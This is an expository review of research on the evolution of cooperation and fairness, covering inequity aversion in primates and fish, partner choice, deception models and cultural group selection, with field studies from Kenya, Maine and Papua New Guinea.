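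Tamarins and marmosets are the hardest case for this hypothesis. They are among the most cooperative primates, with parents and older offspring raising the young together, and Brosnan originally predicted that they would react to inequity. When they did not, she argued that a mate is too hard to replace to be worth leaving over the difference between a grape and a piece of cucumber. This explanation is reasonable, because her hypothesis takes into account what an animal loses by leaving its partner. But if cooperative species may or may not react depending on how much partners need each other, the hypothesis can only make a useful prediction if researchers measure that need before the test.

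Brosnan also predicts from this explanation that animals should be especially sensitive to inequity while they are still choosing a mate. She cites a 2016 study in which male marmosets living with a mate but without offspring reacted to inequity. However, the same males reacted less when paired with a stranger, whom they could have left without losing anything, and females did not show this difference. Chimpanzees provide a better-supported example. A group that had lived together for more than 30 years reacted much less than a group with a shorter history at the same facility, as expected if old partners are hard to replace. But there were only two groups, and they may have differed in other ways.

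### From protest to restraint

In 2014 Brosnan and de Waal extended the hypothesis to explain advantageous inequity aversion. They proposed that animals that depend on cooperation first come to protest when they get less than a partner. Some species then come to give up part of their advantage when they would get more, because a partner who feels cheated may leave. An animal that does this loses some food but keeps the partnership, and may gain a reputation that attracts other partners.

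The second stage should be rarer because the animal has to turn down something good within its reach, and it needs either some grasp of how its partner will react or an emotion that has the same effect. Brosnan and de Waal think humans went further still, since people can plan far ahead, discuss one another's conduct, and judge a division by a standard that applies to everybody. In their view, people care about equal shares for the sake of continued cooperation.

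Among nonhuman animals, only chimpanzees had shown signs of the second stage. In a 2010 exchange study by Brosnan and her colleagues, chimpanzees refused a preferred food more often when their partner got something worse than when both got the preferred food. They reacted even more strongly when they got less than their partner.

The other evidence comes from a version of the ultimatum game that Proctor and colleagues published in 2013. One chimpanzee chose between a token for an equal split of the food and a token for a split in its own favour. It then had to pass the chosen token to its partner, who could hand it to the experimenter or keep it. The choosers picked the equal split more often when they needed the partner's agreement.

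Although this looks like an attempt to avoid a refusal, the choosers may have been trying to avoid a quarrel. No partner in the experiment ever refused, but some spat water at the chooser or hit the mesh between them. An earlier ultimatum study that used a different method found that chimpanzees offered the smallest amount they could. Because these two results from the same species conflict, the evidence for the second stage is much weaker than the evidence for the first.

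If Brosnan and de Waal are right, the two dislikes in Fehr and Schmidt's formula evolved for different reasons. The dislike of getting less than a partner protects an animal from a bad partner, and the dislike of getting more keeps a good partner from leaving. That would make it less surprising that Nunnari and Pozzi found almost no correlation between the two in people, although a correlation across individuals cannot show how either evolved.

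### How much thinking cooperation needs

In *Cooperation and deception* (2010), Brosnan and Bshary consider the wider question of how animals keep cooperation going, and argue that much of the theory matches the evidence poorly. Theorists have built detailed models of reciprocity, partly because they are interested in humans, but relatively few examples from other species fit these models. Many models also assume that animals remember everything and gather information without effort, whereas real animals seem to use rules of thumb, such as favouring a partner they have come to like. Brosnan and Bshary deliberately leave aside the debate over group selection, cultural or otherwise, so their criticism of reciprocity models does not settle whether Boyd and Richerson are right.

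Reciprocity may be more common in animals than some researchers suggest. *Coordinated vigilance provides evidence for direct reciprocity in coral reef fishes* describes pairs of rabbitfish in which one keeps watch while the other feeds, and then they swap. Each fish has only one partner and they swap quickly, so neither has to remember much. Observation alone cannot prove that each fish would stop keeping watch if the other did, but the example suggests reciprocity can work in animals with modest cognitive abilities if the exchange is simple enough.

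Brosnan and colleagues also describe cooperation between partners that have no brain. Beans and related plants house bacteria in nodules on their roots and feed them sugars in exchange for nitrogen. Some strains take the sugars but supply little nitrogen. The plant grows more roots where it receives a lot of nitrogen and fewer where it receives little, which rewards good strains and starves bad ones. It needs no memory, because it responds to nitrogen as it arrives, and it need not recognise individual bacteria, because they stay in place. It also loses nothing by cutting off a bad strain, because it is only growing its roots where they get more nitrogen.

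Cooperation becomes harder when partners move about and return favours later, because an animal must recognise its partners and remember how they behaved. Simple learning can also discourage cooperation, since most animals connect an action with its result only if the two are seconds or minutes apart. An animal that shares food today and receives help next week may learn only that sharing leaves it hungry. Stable cooperation therefore requires little intelligence in some settings but a lot in others.

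The same reasoning explains why leaving should be more common than punishing. An animal that leaves a cheating partner benefits at once, so leaving is easy to learn. Punishing takes time or energy now and brings better treatment later, if at all, so simple learning discourages it. Brosnan and her co-authors suggest that emotions can solve this problem by making a useful act feel rewarding, or a bad bargain feel unpleasant, before its consequences arrive. On this view, an animal frustrated by a partner's larger share can respond without calculating the effect on future hunts.

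### Cleaner fish

The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that Bshary has studied for many years, is a good test of how much animal partnerships depend on inequity aversion. Cleaners eat parasites off the skin of larger fish, known as clients, but can cheat by biting off the client's mucus. A cheated client tends to visit another cleaner next time. Cleaners also cheat less when other fish are watching, because bystanders avoid a cleaner they have seen cheat. This is one of the few non-human systems in which researchers have demonstrated punishment. Clients chase cleaners that bite them, and a male cleaner chases his female partner if she bites a client they are serving together.

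Cleaner fish thus have partner choice, reputation and punishment, and they cooperate with unrelated partners all day. Yet Raihani, McAuliffe, Brosnan and Bshary tested mated pairs in 2012 and found no evidence that the fish objected to getting less than their partner. We would expect them to object if inequity aversion were a general safeguard of cooperation.

Brosnan explains this in the same way as the result for tamarins. A mated pair of cleaners depend on each other, so neither should leave over a small difference in food. That may be why they stay, but under her hypothesis an animal that would lose too much by leaving should punish its partner instead. Male cleaners do punish their partners, but for cheating. When a female bites a client, the client leaves and the male loses his meal too, but he loses nothing when an experimenter gives her better food.

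Inequity aversion is not necessary for protecting a partnership, because an organism can drop a bad partner by comparing what it gets from one partner with what it gets from another. A client fish can leave a cleaner that bites it without knowing how much the cleaner gained, and a bean plant responds to the nitrogen it receives from its bacteria without measuring how well they are doing. Inequity aversion would be most useful to an animal that, like the hunter with three pieces of food, cannot tell from its own share how much there was to divide.

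## The case that individual advantage is enough

Partner choice, reputation and punishment can explain why cleaner fish cooperate with their clients, without any competition between groups of fish. Bshary thinks human kindness may have similar causes. In *Why humans might help strangers*, he and the biologist Nichola Raihani look for ways that helping a stranger could leave the helper better off without competition between groups. Bshary therefore sides with the critics of Boyd and Richerson's cultural account, as does Lehmann, whose models suggested that copying can make it harder for altruism to evolve.

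Raihani and Bshary also point out a problem for the cultural account. Competition between groups should favour helping one's own people and perhaps harming outsiders, but many players in anonymous laboratory games give to strangers they have no reason to think are their own people. The critics agree that selection on individuals can explain this giving, but disagree about whether it is a mistake or a good bet.

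### Kindness as a mistake

According to the mismatch hypothesis, people help strangers by mistake, applying a habit that benefited the helper in small bands. Other human tendencies seem to have a similar history. People develop phobias of snakes and spiders more readily than of cars and guns, and they overeat sugar and fat, which used to be scarce.

People can tell these situations apart, which weakens the hypothesis. They give more in public than in private, favour relatives, and cooperate less when a relationship is about to end. But this does not refute the hypothesis, because many people still give something when they are anonymous and will not meet the other player again.

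Boyd and Richerson dispute the assumption about small bands. In their 2022 review, they describe large shared works as well as the communal hunts. Every spring the Yurok of northern California built a weir across the Klamath River to catch salmon. Several hundred men cut the timber and about 70 built the weir, which they took down after ten days so that the fish could continue upriver. On the island of Mer in the Torres Strait, a typical stone fish trap was 300 metres long and needed about 150 tonnes of rock, or about 4,300 trips by people carrying 35 kilograms each. At Toolondo in south-eastern Australia, Aboriginal people dug a canal 2.5 kilometres long to extend the habitat of eels.

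Foragers also fought and made alliances on this scale. William Buckley, whom the British transported to Australia in 1803, escaped and spent most of the next 35 years with an Aboriginal group. He described an attack on his group by 300 men. The Murngin, another Aboriginal people, had a name for regional wars that involved several tribes. Boyd and Richerson also cite peace-making and trade between groups. Kinship and reciprocity cannot easily explain cooperation on this scale.

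But these cases are too recent to have shaped human psychology, as Boyd and Richerson acknowledge. For earlier periods they rely on the remains of mass kills, such as bison at Gran Dolina in Spain about 400,000 years ago and reindeer at Salzgitter-Lebenstedt in Germany about 54,000 years ago. The bones are good evidence that hunters killed many animals at once, but archaeologists have to infer the number of hunters from things like the width of the valley.

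Migliano and Vinicius, in *Hunter-Gatherer Sociality and the Origins of Human Normative Thinking*, reply that large-scale cooperation is "surprisingly rare" among living foragers, whereas cooperation in small hunting parties and in childcare is almost universal. Boyd and Richerson's partial answer is that by the time most ethnographers arrived, rifles had made communal caribou hunts unnecessary and states had suppressed large wars.

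Migliano and Vinicius do not defend the mismatch hypothesis, however. They report that forager camps consist mostly of unrelated people who move often, so a person may deal with hundreds or thousands of others in a lifetime. If early humans lived this way, they met many people outside their families, even if they seldom worked in large groups.

The evidence against isolated bands is stronger than the evidence for very ancient mass cooperation, but neither shows that competition between groups was responsible for cooperation. *How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation* (Glowacki and Lew-Levy, 2022) lists reciprocal exchange, reputation and risk-sharing alongside social norms, and individuals can benefit from all of these.

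### Kindness as a good bet

Raihani and Bshary prefer explanations in which helping strangers benefits the helper on average, even though the helper sometimes gets nothing back. A meerkat that runs from every alarm call wastes energy on false alarms, but ignoring a real one could kill it. Similarly, suppose helping a stranger costs 1 token and refusing forfeits a partnership worth 20 tokens if the two meet again. Someone who is unsure whether they will should help if the chance of meeting again is above 5 per cent.

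Simulations by Andrew Delton and colleagues support this reasoning. Their agents either always defected or played tit-for-tat, and selection favoured cooperating even in encounters that turned out to be the last. But a tit-for-tat player whose partner starts by defecting won't cooperate again until the partner does, and the defectors never did. When Matthew Zefferman added agents that could forgive, or could start cooperating once they met someone again, the advantage of cooperating shrank greatly and sometimes reversed. In the example above, if a forgiving stranger would withhold only 2 tokens' worth of help after a refusal, the chance of meeting again would have to exceed 50 per cent for helping to be worthwhile. Experiments can test whether people forgive this easily.

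The same bet can apply to being watched. Someone who can never be sure she is unobserved may do best to behave well most of the time, especially since gossip can reach people who saw nothing. People are more generous in public. Some experiments suggested that even a picture of eyes makes them more generous, but others failed to repeat the result, including one by Raihani and Bshary themselves.

Strangers can also limit how much they have to trust each other by trading in small steps. If two traders want to swap ten skins for ten knives, they can hand over one item at a time, and either can stop as soon as the other does. A cheat then gains one skin instead of ten. Laboratory games usually remove this protection by making both players commit before they see what the other has done.

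Raihani and Bshary's remaining explanation concerns the shape of the benefits. In the public goods game every token adds the same amount to the pot. Some real tasks need only one volunteer, such as clearing a snowdrift from a road. Suppose that getting the job done is worth 10 tokens to everyone and costs the volunteer 2. If nobody else will do it, it pays to do it oneself. When people cannot coordinate, the stable outcome is for each to volunteer some of the time:

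| Group size | How often each person volunteers | How often the job gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 96% |
| 4 | 42% | 88% |
| 50 | 3% | 81% |

Cooperators and free riders can therefore coexist without punishment, kinship or repeated meetings. Raihani and Bshary suggest that group defence and the punishment of free riders may work similarly, because extra defenders or punishers may add little once there are enough of them.

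This argument is less help in explaining the large works that Boyd and Richerson describe. A fish trap with a gap in it catches few fish, so its benefits are not proportional to the effort of building it. But the trap needs thousands of loads of stone, and one man's loads determine whether it is finished only if the others carry almost exactly the rest. Boyd and Richerson accept that punishing a coward by confronting him may improve a man's standing or weaken a rival. They object that this works only where people already agree that cowards deserve punishment, because without that shared norm the confrontation is just a quarrel between two men.

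These explanations are closer to the mismatch hypothesis than they first appear. Raihani and Bshary also conclude that giving in a truly anonymous, one-off laboratory game does not benefit the giver, but they disagree with the hypothesis about the conditions that produced the habit of giving. They think it evolved among people who did meet strangers but could rarely be sure that they would not meet them again, or that nobody was watching.

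### Fairness from partner choice

Partner choice might explain why people prefer fair shares as well as why they are willing to help. In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) argue that human fairness evolved because people could choose whom to work with.

Imagine a fishing village where two people in a boat catch 12 fish a day and one person alone catches 4. A stingy boat owner keeps 7 and gives his helper 5. She accepts because 5 is better than 4. Then another owner, who has been fishing alone, offers her 6. She moves to his boat, so he now gets 6 fish instead of 4, while the stingy owner drops from 7 to 4. If people can easily switch between owning a boat and helping on one, offers should settle at 6. An owner who gave away 7 would keep only 5 and would do better as someone else's helper.

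Someone in this village who likes equal shares would keep good partners and leave bad ones without calculating anything, much as animals do in Brosnan and de Waal's account. Skilled helpers could ask for more because they would catch more on their own, so a sense of fairness shaped this way should also reflect what each person contributes.

The result depends on both sides having similar alternatives. If there are ten boats and twenty helpers, ten helpers have to fish alone for 4 fish each, so any of them would accept 5. The stingy owner can then keep his 7. Partner choice leads to equal shares among people who are equally hard to replace, but it can also support very unequal shares when some people are easier to replace than others.

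Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, supports the general approach but thinks its account of what is distinctively human is incomplete, because people often set merit aside to help someone in need. A sick fisherman who catches nothing is a poor partner, yet his neighbours may feed him. They could be doing so because they expect him to recover and be a useful partner again, but that would not explain feeding him if he is dying.

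Leaving is also a weaker remedy in a large group than in a boat. A helper can switch to another boat owner without harming anyone else, but a villager who moves away because one neighbour shirks in war also loses all his other neighbours. The group can solve this by expelling the shirker, if its members can agree on who he is.

### Deception

Reputation and partner choice reward people for seeming cooperative, which gives uncooperative people a reason to lie. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, modelled a population with three types. Conditional cooperators try to help only other cooperators. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they hide it, which lowers their fitness.

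In one version, helping lowers the giver's payoff by 0.5 and raises the recipient's by 1.5, so a cooperator among cooperators gains 1 per round. Cooperators help an honest defector by mistake 20 per cent of the time. If deception succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a deceiver gets help in 84 per cent of encounters, for an average gain of 1.26. Deceivers therefore spread if lying lowers their payoff by less than 0.26. Once they have replaced the cooperators, cooperation is gone and they have nobody left to exploit. Honest defectors then replace them because they avoid the loss from lying. If deception succeeds only half the time, a deceiver gains an average of just 0.9 from help, so deceivers cannot spread among cooperators.

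Cooperators may also get better at spotting deception as it becomes more common, in which case cooperators and deceivers can coexist. If lying reduces a deceiver's payoff by 0.2 and its success rate falls proportionally as the share of deceivers rises, the model settles at about 68 per cent cooperators and 32 per cent deceivers. The average gain for everybody is then about 0.56 instead of 1.

McNally and Jackson looked for the same pattern in 24 species of non-human primate. They gave a species one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. Species with more points had more reports of deception, even after allowing for relative neocortex size and the amount of research on each species. But most of these reports are anecdotes, and McNally and Jackson present the comparison as initial support rather than an authoritative test.

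The model gives a reason to doubt that reputation alone can sustain cooperation where behaviour is hard to check. It does not rule reputation out, because the outcome depends on how often the lies work. People who want to rely on reputation would therefore benefit from better monitoring, which they may have to build.

### Institutions that people design

Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, argues that people build institutions, and mainly in their own interest. He defines institutions as rules and organisations that change what individuals gain by cooperating or cheating.

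His main example is the Turkish fishing village of Alanya, which was overfishing its waters in the 1970s. After about ten years of trial and error, the fishermen settled on a system of fishing rights that benefited all of them and made cheating easy to detect. They did not copy a more successful village or defeat a less successful one. Water users in California likewise negotiated limits on pumping from a shared groundwater basin. Many communities solve the second-order free-rider problem by letting guards keep the fines they collect, so that the guards gain from punishing.

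Smith doubts that conformity or a special psychology for norms explains much of human cooperation. When players in economic games could copy others, they tended to copy those who earned most, who were also the most selfish, so copying often reduced cooperation. People also do not always follow the norms they profess. Mukogodo parents in Kenya say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters. Experiments that tested whether people punish to uphold norms or to get better treatment later found that they punished when it was likely to improve their treatment, rather than punishing anyone who broke a norm.

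Smith also questions whether punishment stabilises all kinds of rules. If it did, moral codes should differ widely, but a survey of 60 cultures found that people everywhere approved of much the same things, including helping relatives, returning favours and being brave. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Smith concedes, groups with harmful rules may already have disappeared, which is what Boyd and Richerson would expect.

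An institution is itself a cooperative project, though. Somebody has to pay for the guards, and the guards have to refuse bribes. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) shows how reputation could sustain an institution even when it is too weak to sustain the original cooperation directly. One example is Japanese villages that shared a forest. Each villager gained by taking too much wood, and his neighbours could rarely catch him. The villages hired "detectives" to find and fine offenders. A detective could abuse his position too, but people were more likely to notice, and he would then lose his good reputation.

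In the model, a person deals with a stranger in half of her rounds. The stranger first decides whether to trust her. If he does, she gains 2 units and can then return the favour or cheat. In the other rounds, she can contribute to an institution. The next stranger may learn what she did in the previous round, with a 25 per cent chance for a favour and a 75 per cent chance for a contribution.

Suppose that returning a favour costs a player 0.4 units. A stranger's trust is worth 2 units to her, but she has only a 0.5 chance of meeting a stranger in the next round, and only a 0.25 chance that the stranger has heard about the favour. Returning it therefore gains her 0.25 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.25 units through her reputation. This is less than the cost, so she does better to cheat, however patient she is. A contribution costs about 0.13 units and gains her up to 0.75, because people are more likely to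 hear about it. She therefore does better to contribute, as long as strangers trust contributors.

The institution spends half of the contributions on fining cheats and half on monitoring favours. If everyone contributes, the incentives to return a favour are as follows:

| | No institution | Inefficient institution | Efficient institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives produced per unit contributed | – | 0.33 | 3 |
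| Cost of returning a favour, less the fine for cheating | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the next stranger hears of it | 25% | 31% | 75% |
| Approximate value to her reputation | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

Anyone reasonably patient returns the favour under the efficient institution, but people still cheat under the inefficient one because its fines and monitoring are too weak. Lie-Panis and colleagues compare a good institution to a pulley, which lets a person lift a load that would otherwise be too heavy.

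The model contains no competition between groups, and contributors gain nothing except a better reputation. This answers the claim that large-scale cooperation must involve a sacrifice, but only if people can judge contributors more easily than they can judge everybody else. That is plausible for a detective whom the whole village watches, and less so for an official who takes bribes in private. An official who hides his corruption well would enjoy a good reputation while weakening the institution.

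It also leaves open how a society gets its first institution. If strangers ignored whether a person had contributed, nobody would gain by contributing, so a society without an institution could stay that way. Smith answers that people notice the problem and negotiate, although he admits that large projects often fail. Alanya and California are good evidence that people can redesign their own rules, but both are in modern states, so they are weak evidence of what foragers could do without courts or written agreements.

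Smith accepts that larger and better-organised groups have repeatedly displaced others, and that some institutions may be too burdensome to last without competition from rival groups. Water districts near the Californian basin later borrowed its rules, which he says could count as cultural group selection. Boyd wrote in 2017 that the theory concerns competition between stable social arrangements and does not predict that people will be altruists. The two sides can therefore agree that people usually follow norms because they benefit from doing so, but they still disagree about how long groups remain stuck with bad norms. Competition between groups has time to remove those with bad rules if such rules usually last for centuries, but it has little left to explain if most groups can repair their rules within ten years, as Alanya did.

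## Do cultural groups differ and compete in the way the theory needs?

Alanya's fishermen repaired their rules without competing against another village, but we can't tell from one village how common that is. Richerson and colleagues list what should be true if competition between cultural groups shaped human cooperation. People should learn norms from others in their group, groups should differ in their norms, and those differences should often decide which groups succeed. The norms that survive should then benefit the group.

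Critics who think individual advantage is enough to explain cooperation expect it to depend on local conditions, such as how long neighbours stay together, and so to vary even between villages with the same culture. They also expect rules to spread because the people who adopt them gain, whether or not their group outcompetes others.

### How much neighbouring groups differ

The between-group share of variation, *F*, determines how far a trait's gains between groups must exceed its losses within them for the trait to spread. Bell and colleagues compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring populations, using the World Values Survey of attitudes and beliefs to measure cultural differences between countries. They concluded that selection between groups has much more scope to act on culture than on genes. They add that they have good reasons to think their cultural estimates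 are too low, in a passage quoted in Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis*.

In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) show how large the gap can be. They measured norms among four herding peoples in northern Kenya and collected other researchers' estimates for comparison.

| Comparison | *F* | Gain between groups divided by loss within them must exceed |
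|---|---|---|
| Genes of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | At most 0.002 | At least 499 |
| Norms of clans and territorial sections within the Kenyan peoples | 0.002 to 0.058 | 499 to 16 |
| Norms of the four Kenyan peoples | 0.087 to 0.215 | 10.5 to 3.7 |
| Attitudes in different countries | 0.10 to 0.20 | 9 to 4 |

One earlier genetic estimate, by Bowles, was higher, but other researchers criticised it as inflated.

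Culture leaves more room for group competition than genes do, but the room is still limited. In the four-player public goods game, at an *F* of 0.215, the largest difference between the Kenyan peoples, contributing could spread only if the experimenter multiplied the pot by more than about 4.7, instead of 1.6. Each player would then get back more than a token for every token she gave, so there would be no dilemma. Even this difference is therefore too small for group competition to spread a real sacrifice of this kind. The limit does not apply to norms that punishment already makes worthwhile to follow within each group.

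For norms of that kind, *F* may not be the most useful number. *Why cultural distance can promote* compares populations that have the same *F* but differ in how common a trait is overall. Suppose *F* is 0.1 for two groups of equal size. If half of all the people contribute, 66 per cent of one group and 34 per cent of the other are contributors. If only a tenth contribute, the figures are about 20 and 0.5 per cent. A norm that needs a majority to enforce it could hold in the group with 66 per cent contributors but not in the other three.

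### Differences within one culture

Groups can also differ because of their demography and environment, rather than what their members have learned. Lamba and Mace (2011), in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, objected that studies of cooperation across cultures had mostly sampled one community per society, so they could not separate culture from environment. They ran a public goods game in 16 communities of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India, who live by foraging and small-scale farming. The communities differed about as much as whole societies had in earlier research, and demographic conditions helped predict how people behaved.

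If communities with the same language and customs vary this much, comparing one village from each of two societies may measure a difference between villages rather than between societies. Henrich, Richerson and colleagues (2012) replied that the results extend their own work rather than contradict it, since they too had found large differences between communities of one society. They also pointed out that in Lamba and Mace's analyses, some differences between communities remain that differences between individual players do not explain. People who share a norm may also act on it differently when their circumstances differ.

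Learned norms could have caused the differences, but the reply does not show that they did. The differences could also arise because a community's size, or how much people come and go, affects everyone in it. Even if the differences are learned, much of the variation is between villages of one people, whereas the theory is mainly about competition between whole peoples.

Evidence from Agta foragers in the Philippines supports the critics' emphasis on local conditions. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports that the stability of a camp affected how much its members cooperated reciprocally. The players divided resources among people they knew instead of anonymous strangers, and their choices corresponded to how they cooperated in everyday life. Reciprocity would predict the effect of stability, because people who stay together have more chances to repay a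 favour. But they also have longer to learn the same norms, so the result does not rule out a cultural explanation.

### Whom Kenyan herders think they should help

Handley and Mathew tested the more specific prediction that, if competition between groups shaped norms, the norms should favour helping people within whatever kind of group differs most from its rivals. Clans of the same people hardly differ culturally, while different peoples differ much more, so a herder should be willing to help a stranger from another clan of his own people but less willing to help one from another people.

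The Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana suit the test because they compete for pasture and water and raid one another's livestock. Handley and Mathew asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about helping, crime, raiding, family life and customs that mark group membership. They used the answers to calculate *F* for each pair of groups.

Participants also heard 16 short stories in which the main character could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing animals. The stranger could belong to the main character's own clan, another clan of the same people, or a neighbouring people. Each participant heard about only one kind of stranger and judged whether the main character's actions were right or wrong.

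Participants endorsed cooperation less often when *F* was higher. A rise from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance of endorsement. Distance between the groups made no significant difference once the analysis controlled for *F*. In the stories, participants most often supported helping a hungry woman who needed a share of relief food and an injured man on his way to hospital. They were least willing to trust a stranger to sell a cow in town and bring back the money.

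The result rests on fewer comparisons than the number of participants suggests. Every participant whose stranger came from an unnamed neighbouring people received the same value of *F*, the average for all six pairs of peoples. The analysis therefore shows mainly that participants feel they owe more to their own people than to others. It provides much less evidence about whether help declines steadily as two cultures become more different.

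Some Rendille participants did judge stories about a named people, the Samburu, and the prediction failed. They endorsed cooperating with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, although the Rendille clans are culturally closer to each other. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on their friendship with the stronger Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have deliberately shaped norms to protect this friendship. This explanation is closer to Smith's account of how norms arise.

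Shared history or contact could also produce the overall pattern. Two groups that separated recently may have similar norms and still think of each other as relatives. Groups that trade or intermarry can copy one another's customs and also have practical reasons to help each other. Long hostility could keep groups culturally different and unfriendly, since people have little reason to imitate groups that raid their cattle. In each case, culturally similar groups would be friendlier to each other even if no group had ever outcompeted another.

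The Kenyan data cannot easily rule this out, because *F* and distance are almost interchangeable in the sample, with a correlation of 0.93. Handley and Mathew reply that norms about raiding were the most strongly associated with cooperation but were less correlated with distance, at 0.63. This makes distance alone a less likely explanation. But raiding norms are also the norms that a history of war or alliance would affect most directly, and interviews from one period cannot show whether the norms or the hostility came first.

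Handley and Mathew's best argument for group competition is based on Turkana raiding. In one Turkana area, raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and their elders periodically try to negotiate peace. Yet Turkana norms encourage raids on other peoples while discouraging raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana. Handley and Mathew argue that people who designed norms for their own benefit would have discouraged raids on neighbouring peoples too.

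An account based only on individual advantage has difficulty explaining this, but it has a possible answer. A truce requires someone to punish raiders on both sides, and Turkana warriors can fine their own age-mates but not Samburu warriors. Rules that people design for themselves might therefore stop at the same boundary as rules that spread through group competition. The Borana were the most willing to help other peoples. Handley and Mathew connect this with the influence of Islam, which may extend both norms and their enforcement beyond a single people.

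### How long replacement takes

If a group's norms spread because the group replaces others, they spread only as fast as groups disappear. Richerson and colleagues cite a 1995 study of this process by Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, which used evidence on group extinction in New Guinea.

To see why the rate matters so much, suppose that one group in 50 starts with a protective norm and that a randomly chosen surviving group replaces each group that collapses, much as in the simulation by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich.

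| Yearly chance that a group without the norm collapses | Years until half the groups have it | Years until 49 of 50 have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 260 | 520 |
| 0.5% | 780 | 1,560 |

Even at the simulation's rate of 1.5 per cent, replacement is too slow to explain a change that takes a few decades. It had plenty of time to work over the tens of thousands of years when people lived as foragers, provided that norms lasted for centuries in the groups that had them. Where rules change within a lifetime, groups must be copying one another or designing their own rules.

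### Lobster rules in Maine

Records from the Maine lobster fishery show such rapid changes. Its fishermen belong to "harbor gangs", usually of eight to 50 boats, and each gang claims a stretch of sea. The claims have no legal force, and the gangs defend them by illegally destroying intruders' traps. A fisherman who destroys traps risks violence and prosecution, while the whole gang benefits from the territory.

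In *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, Waring and Acheson (2017) asked whether the fishery's rules spread because they benefited individuals or because they benefited groups.

| Rule | Who gains | How people adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| An escape hole in each trap for small lobsters | The fisherman, who no longer has to throw them back | Individually at first, then an easily passed state law in 1978 |
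| Notching the tails of egg-bearing females so that others leave them | Everyone, at almost no cost to the fisherman | Individually, with a state law in 1948 |
| A limit on the number of traps | The group, if its members all comply | Four island gangs by agreement in the 1970s |
| A limit on new fishermen | Those already fishing in the zone | Six of seven regional zones, by the 2000s |
| Minimum and maximum lobster sizes | The industry, through better breeding | A state law in 1933, after 28 years of argument |

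The escape hole clearly benefits the individual fisherman who uses it. Some fishermen who discovered the benefit kept it secret, and the practice spread once word got out. But a fisherman who limits his traps on his own loses part of his catch to the others. The gangs that managed to impose limits were close-knit island communities whose members could trust one another to comply.

Some evidence also suggests that groups learned from other groups' success. Swan's Island obtained legal protection for its territory and a low trap limit in 1984, and Monhegan Island obtained similar protection in 1998. Fishermen from Isle au Haut saw the benefits and asked the legislature for their own zone in 2002, but they did not get one. A 1995 law created seven larger zones, which all voted for trap limits within three years. Limits on new fishermen then spread from zone to zone.

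Gangs can also win or lose territory by force. Around 1960, fishermen from the upper part of Muscongus Bay began setting traps at its mouth, where other gangs already fished. After years of trap-cutting on both sides, the newcomers turned the area into shared fishing ground.

But gangs rarely die out, split or exchange members, so Waring and Acheson conclude that their rules must have spread mainly by imitation. They acknowledge that they have few well-documented cases of imitation and no direct evidence that gangs copied one another's territorial tactics. Similar harbours facing similar problems could have worked out similar rules separately.

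Their method also makes it easy to find selection on groups, because they often infer it from the fact that a rule benefits a group at some cost to individuals, which would also be true of a rule people deliberately agreed on. The law on lobster sizes looks more like a negotiated response to a crisis. It passed after a collapse in catches and years in which almost a third of lobstermen left the trade, and Maine did not adopt it by defeating or copying a less successful state. The trap limits and protected zones fit group selection better, though the islanders also lobbied for rules they expected to benefit from, as Smith would predict.

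### Repeated meetings and group competition together

Competition can increase cooperation even when no norm has time to spread. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* describes a public goods experiment in which players gave far more when their group was competing with another, even though the experimenters formed new groups every round. Average earnings rose too, unlike in many experiments with punishment. Competition made giving more worthwhile, and the players responded to that incentive. The experiment therefore shows that people cooperate more under competition, but it doesn't show that competition selects their norms.

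*Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) modelled how such behaviour might evolve. It compared repeated meetings within groups, competition between groups, and both together. In the game, two players take turns giving each other any part of a fixed sum, and the experimenter doubles each gift. A player's strategy sets her opening gift and how much she gives in response to what she just received.

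Some players escalate, giving more than they received whenever they can. Others de-escalate by giving less. A third type, which Efferson and colleagues call "ambiguous", gives more than it received in response to small gifts and less in response to large ones. This type undermines cooperation between partners who meet repeatedly, and models of reciprocity usually leave it out.

For example, suppose each player has 10 tokens a round. Two escalators who give each other everything earn 20 tokens each. An ambiguous player gives 2.5 tokens plus half of what she receives. If her partner always gives all 10 tokens, she returns 7.5 and earns 22.5, so her strategy spreads. If her partner instead gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 of what he receives, their gifts shrink until she earns about 19.3, and her strategy does not spread.

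Both of these partners give everything when they meet other escalators, so selection favors neither over the other. The more generous kind can become common by chance, and ambiguous players can then invade. De-escalators then displace the ambiguous players, and cooperation collapses. In the simulations, this happened even when partners met 100 or 1,000 times.

Competition between groups did not reliably produce cooperation on its own either. It worked only when migration was relatively low, the richer group almost always won, and people migrated before they worked together. If they migrated afterwards, they took the benefits of cooperation to other groups before the contest. Competition was also less effective when a cooperative group's neighbours were its own daughter groups, because cooperators were competing with each other.

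Together, the two mechanisms often produced far more cooperation than their separate effects combined. Repeated meetings made escalation worthwhile, and competition removed groups in which escalation had begun to break down. Only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies lay between groups. If cooperating had been a pure sacrifice, the gain between groups would have had to be 13 to 24 times the loss within them for cooperation to spread. Competition could work despite such small differences between groups because it only had to protect a form of cooperation that already benefited those who practised it.

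Efferson and colleagues compared these results with the behaviour of the Ngenika and Perepka, two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. Each player received 5 kina, about half a good day's wage. One player could send any part of this to the other, who could send money back. The experimenter doubled both transfers. The players were anonymous but knew which group their partner came from, and each pair played once.

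Players sent more to partners from their own group. Those who replied also tended to escalate with their own group and de-escalate with the other. Of the three scenarios, only repeated meetings combined with competition regularly produced this pattern. The groups lived about 30 kilometres apart and nobody remembered any fighting between them, so a recent war is unlikely to explain it.

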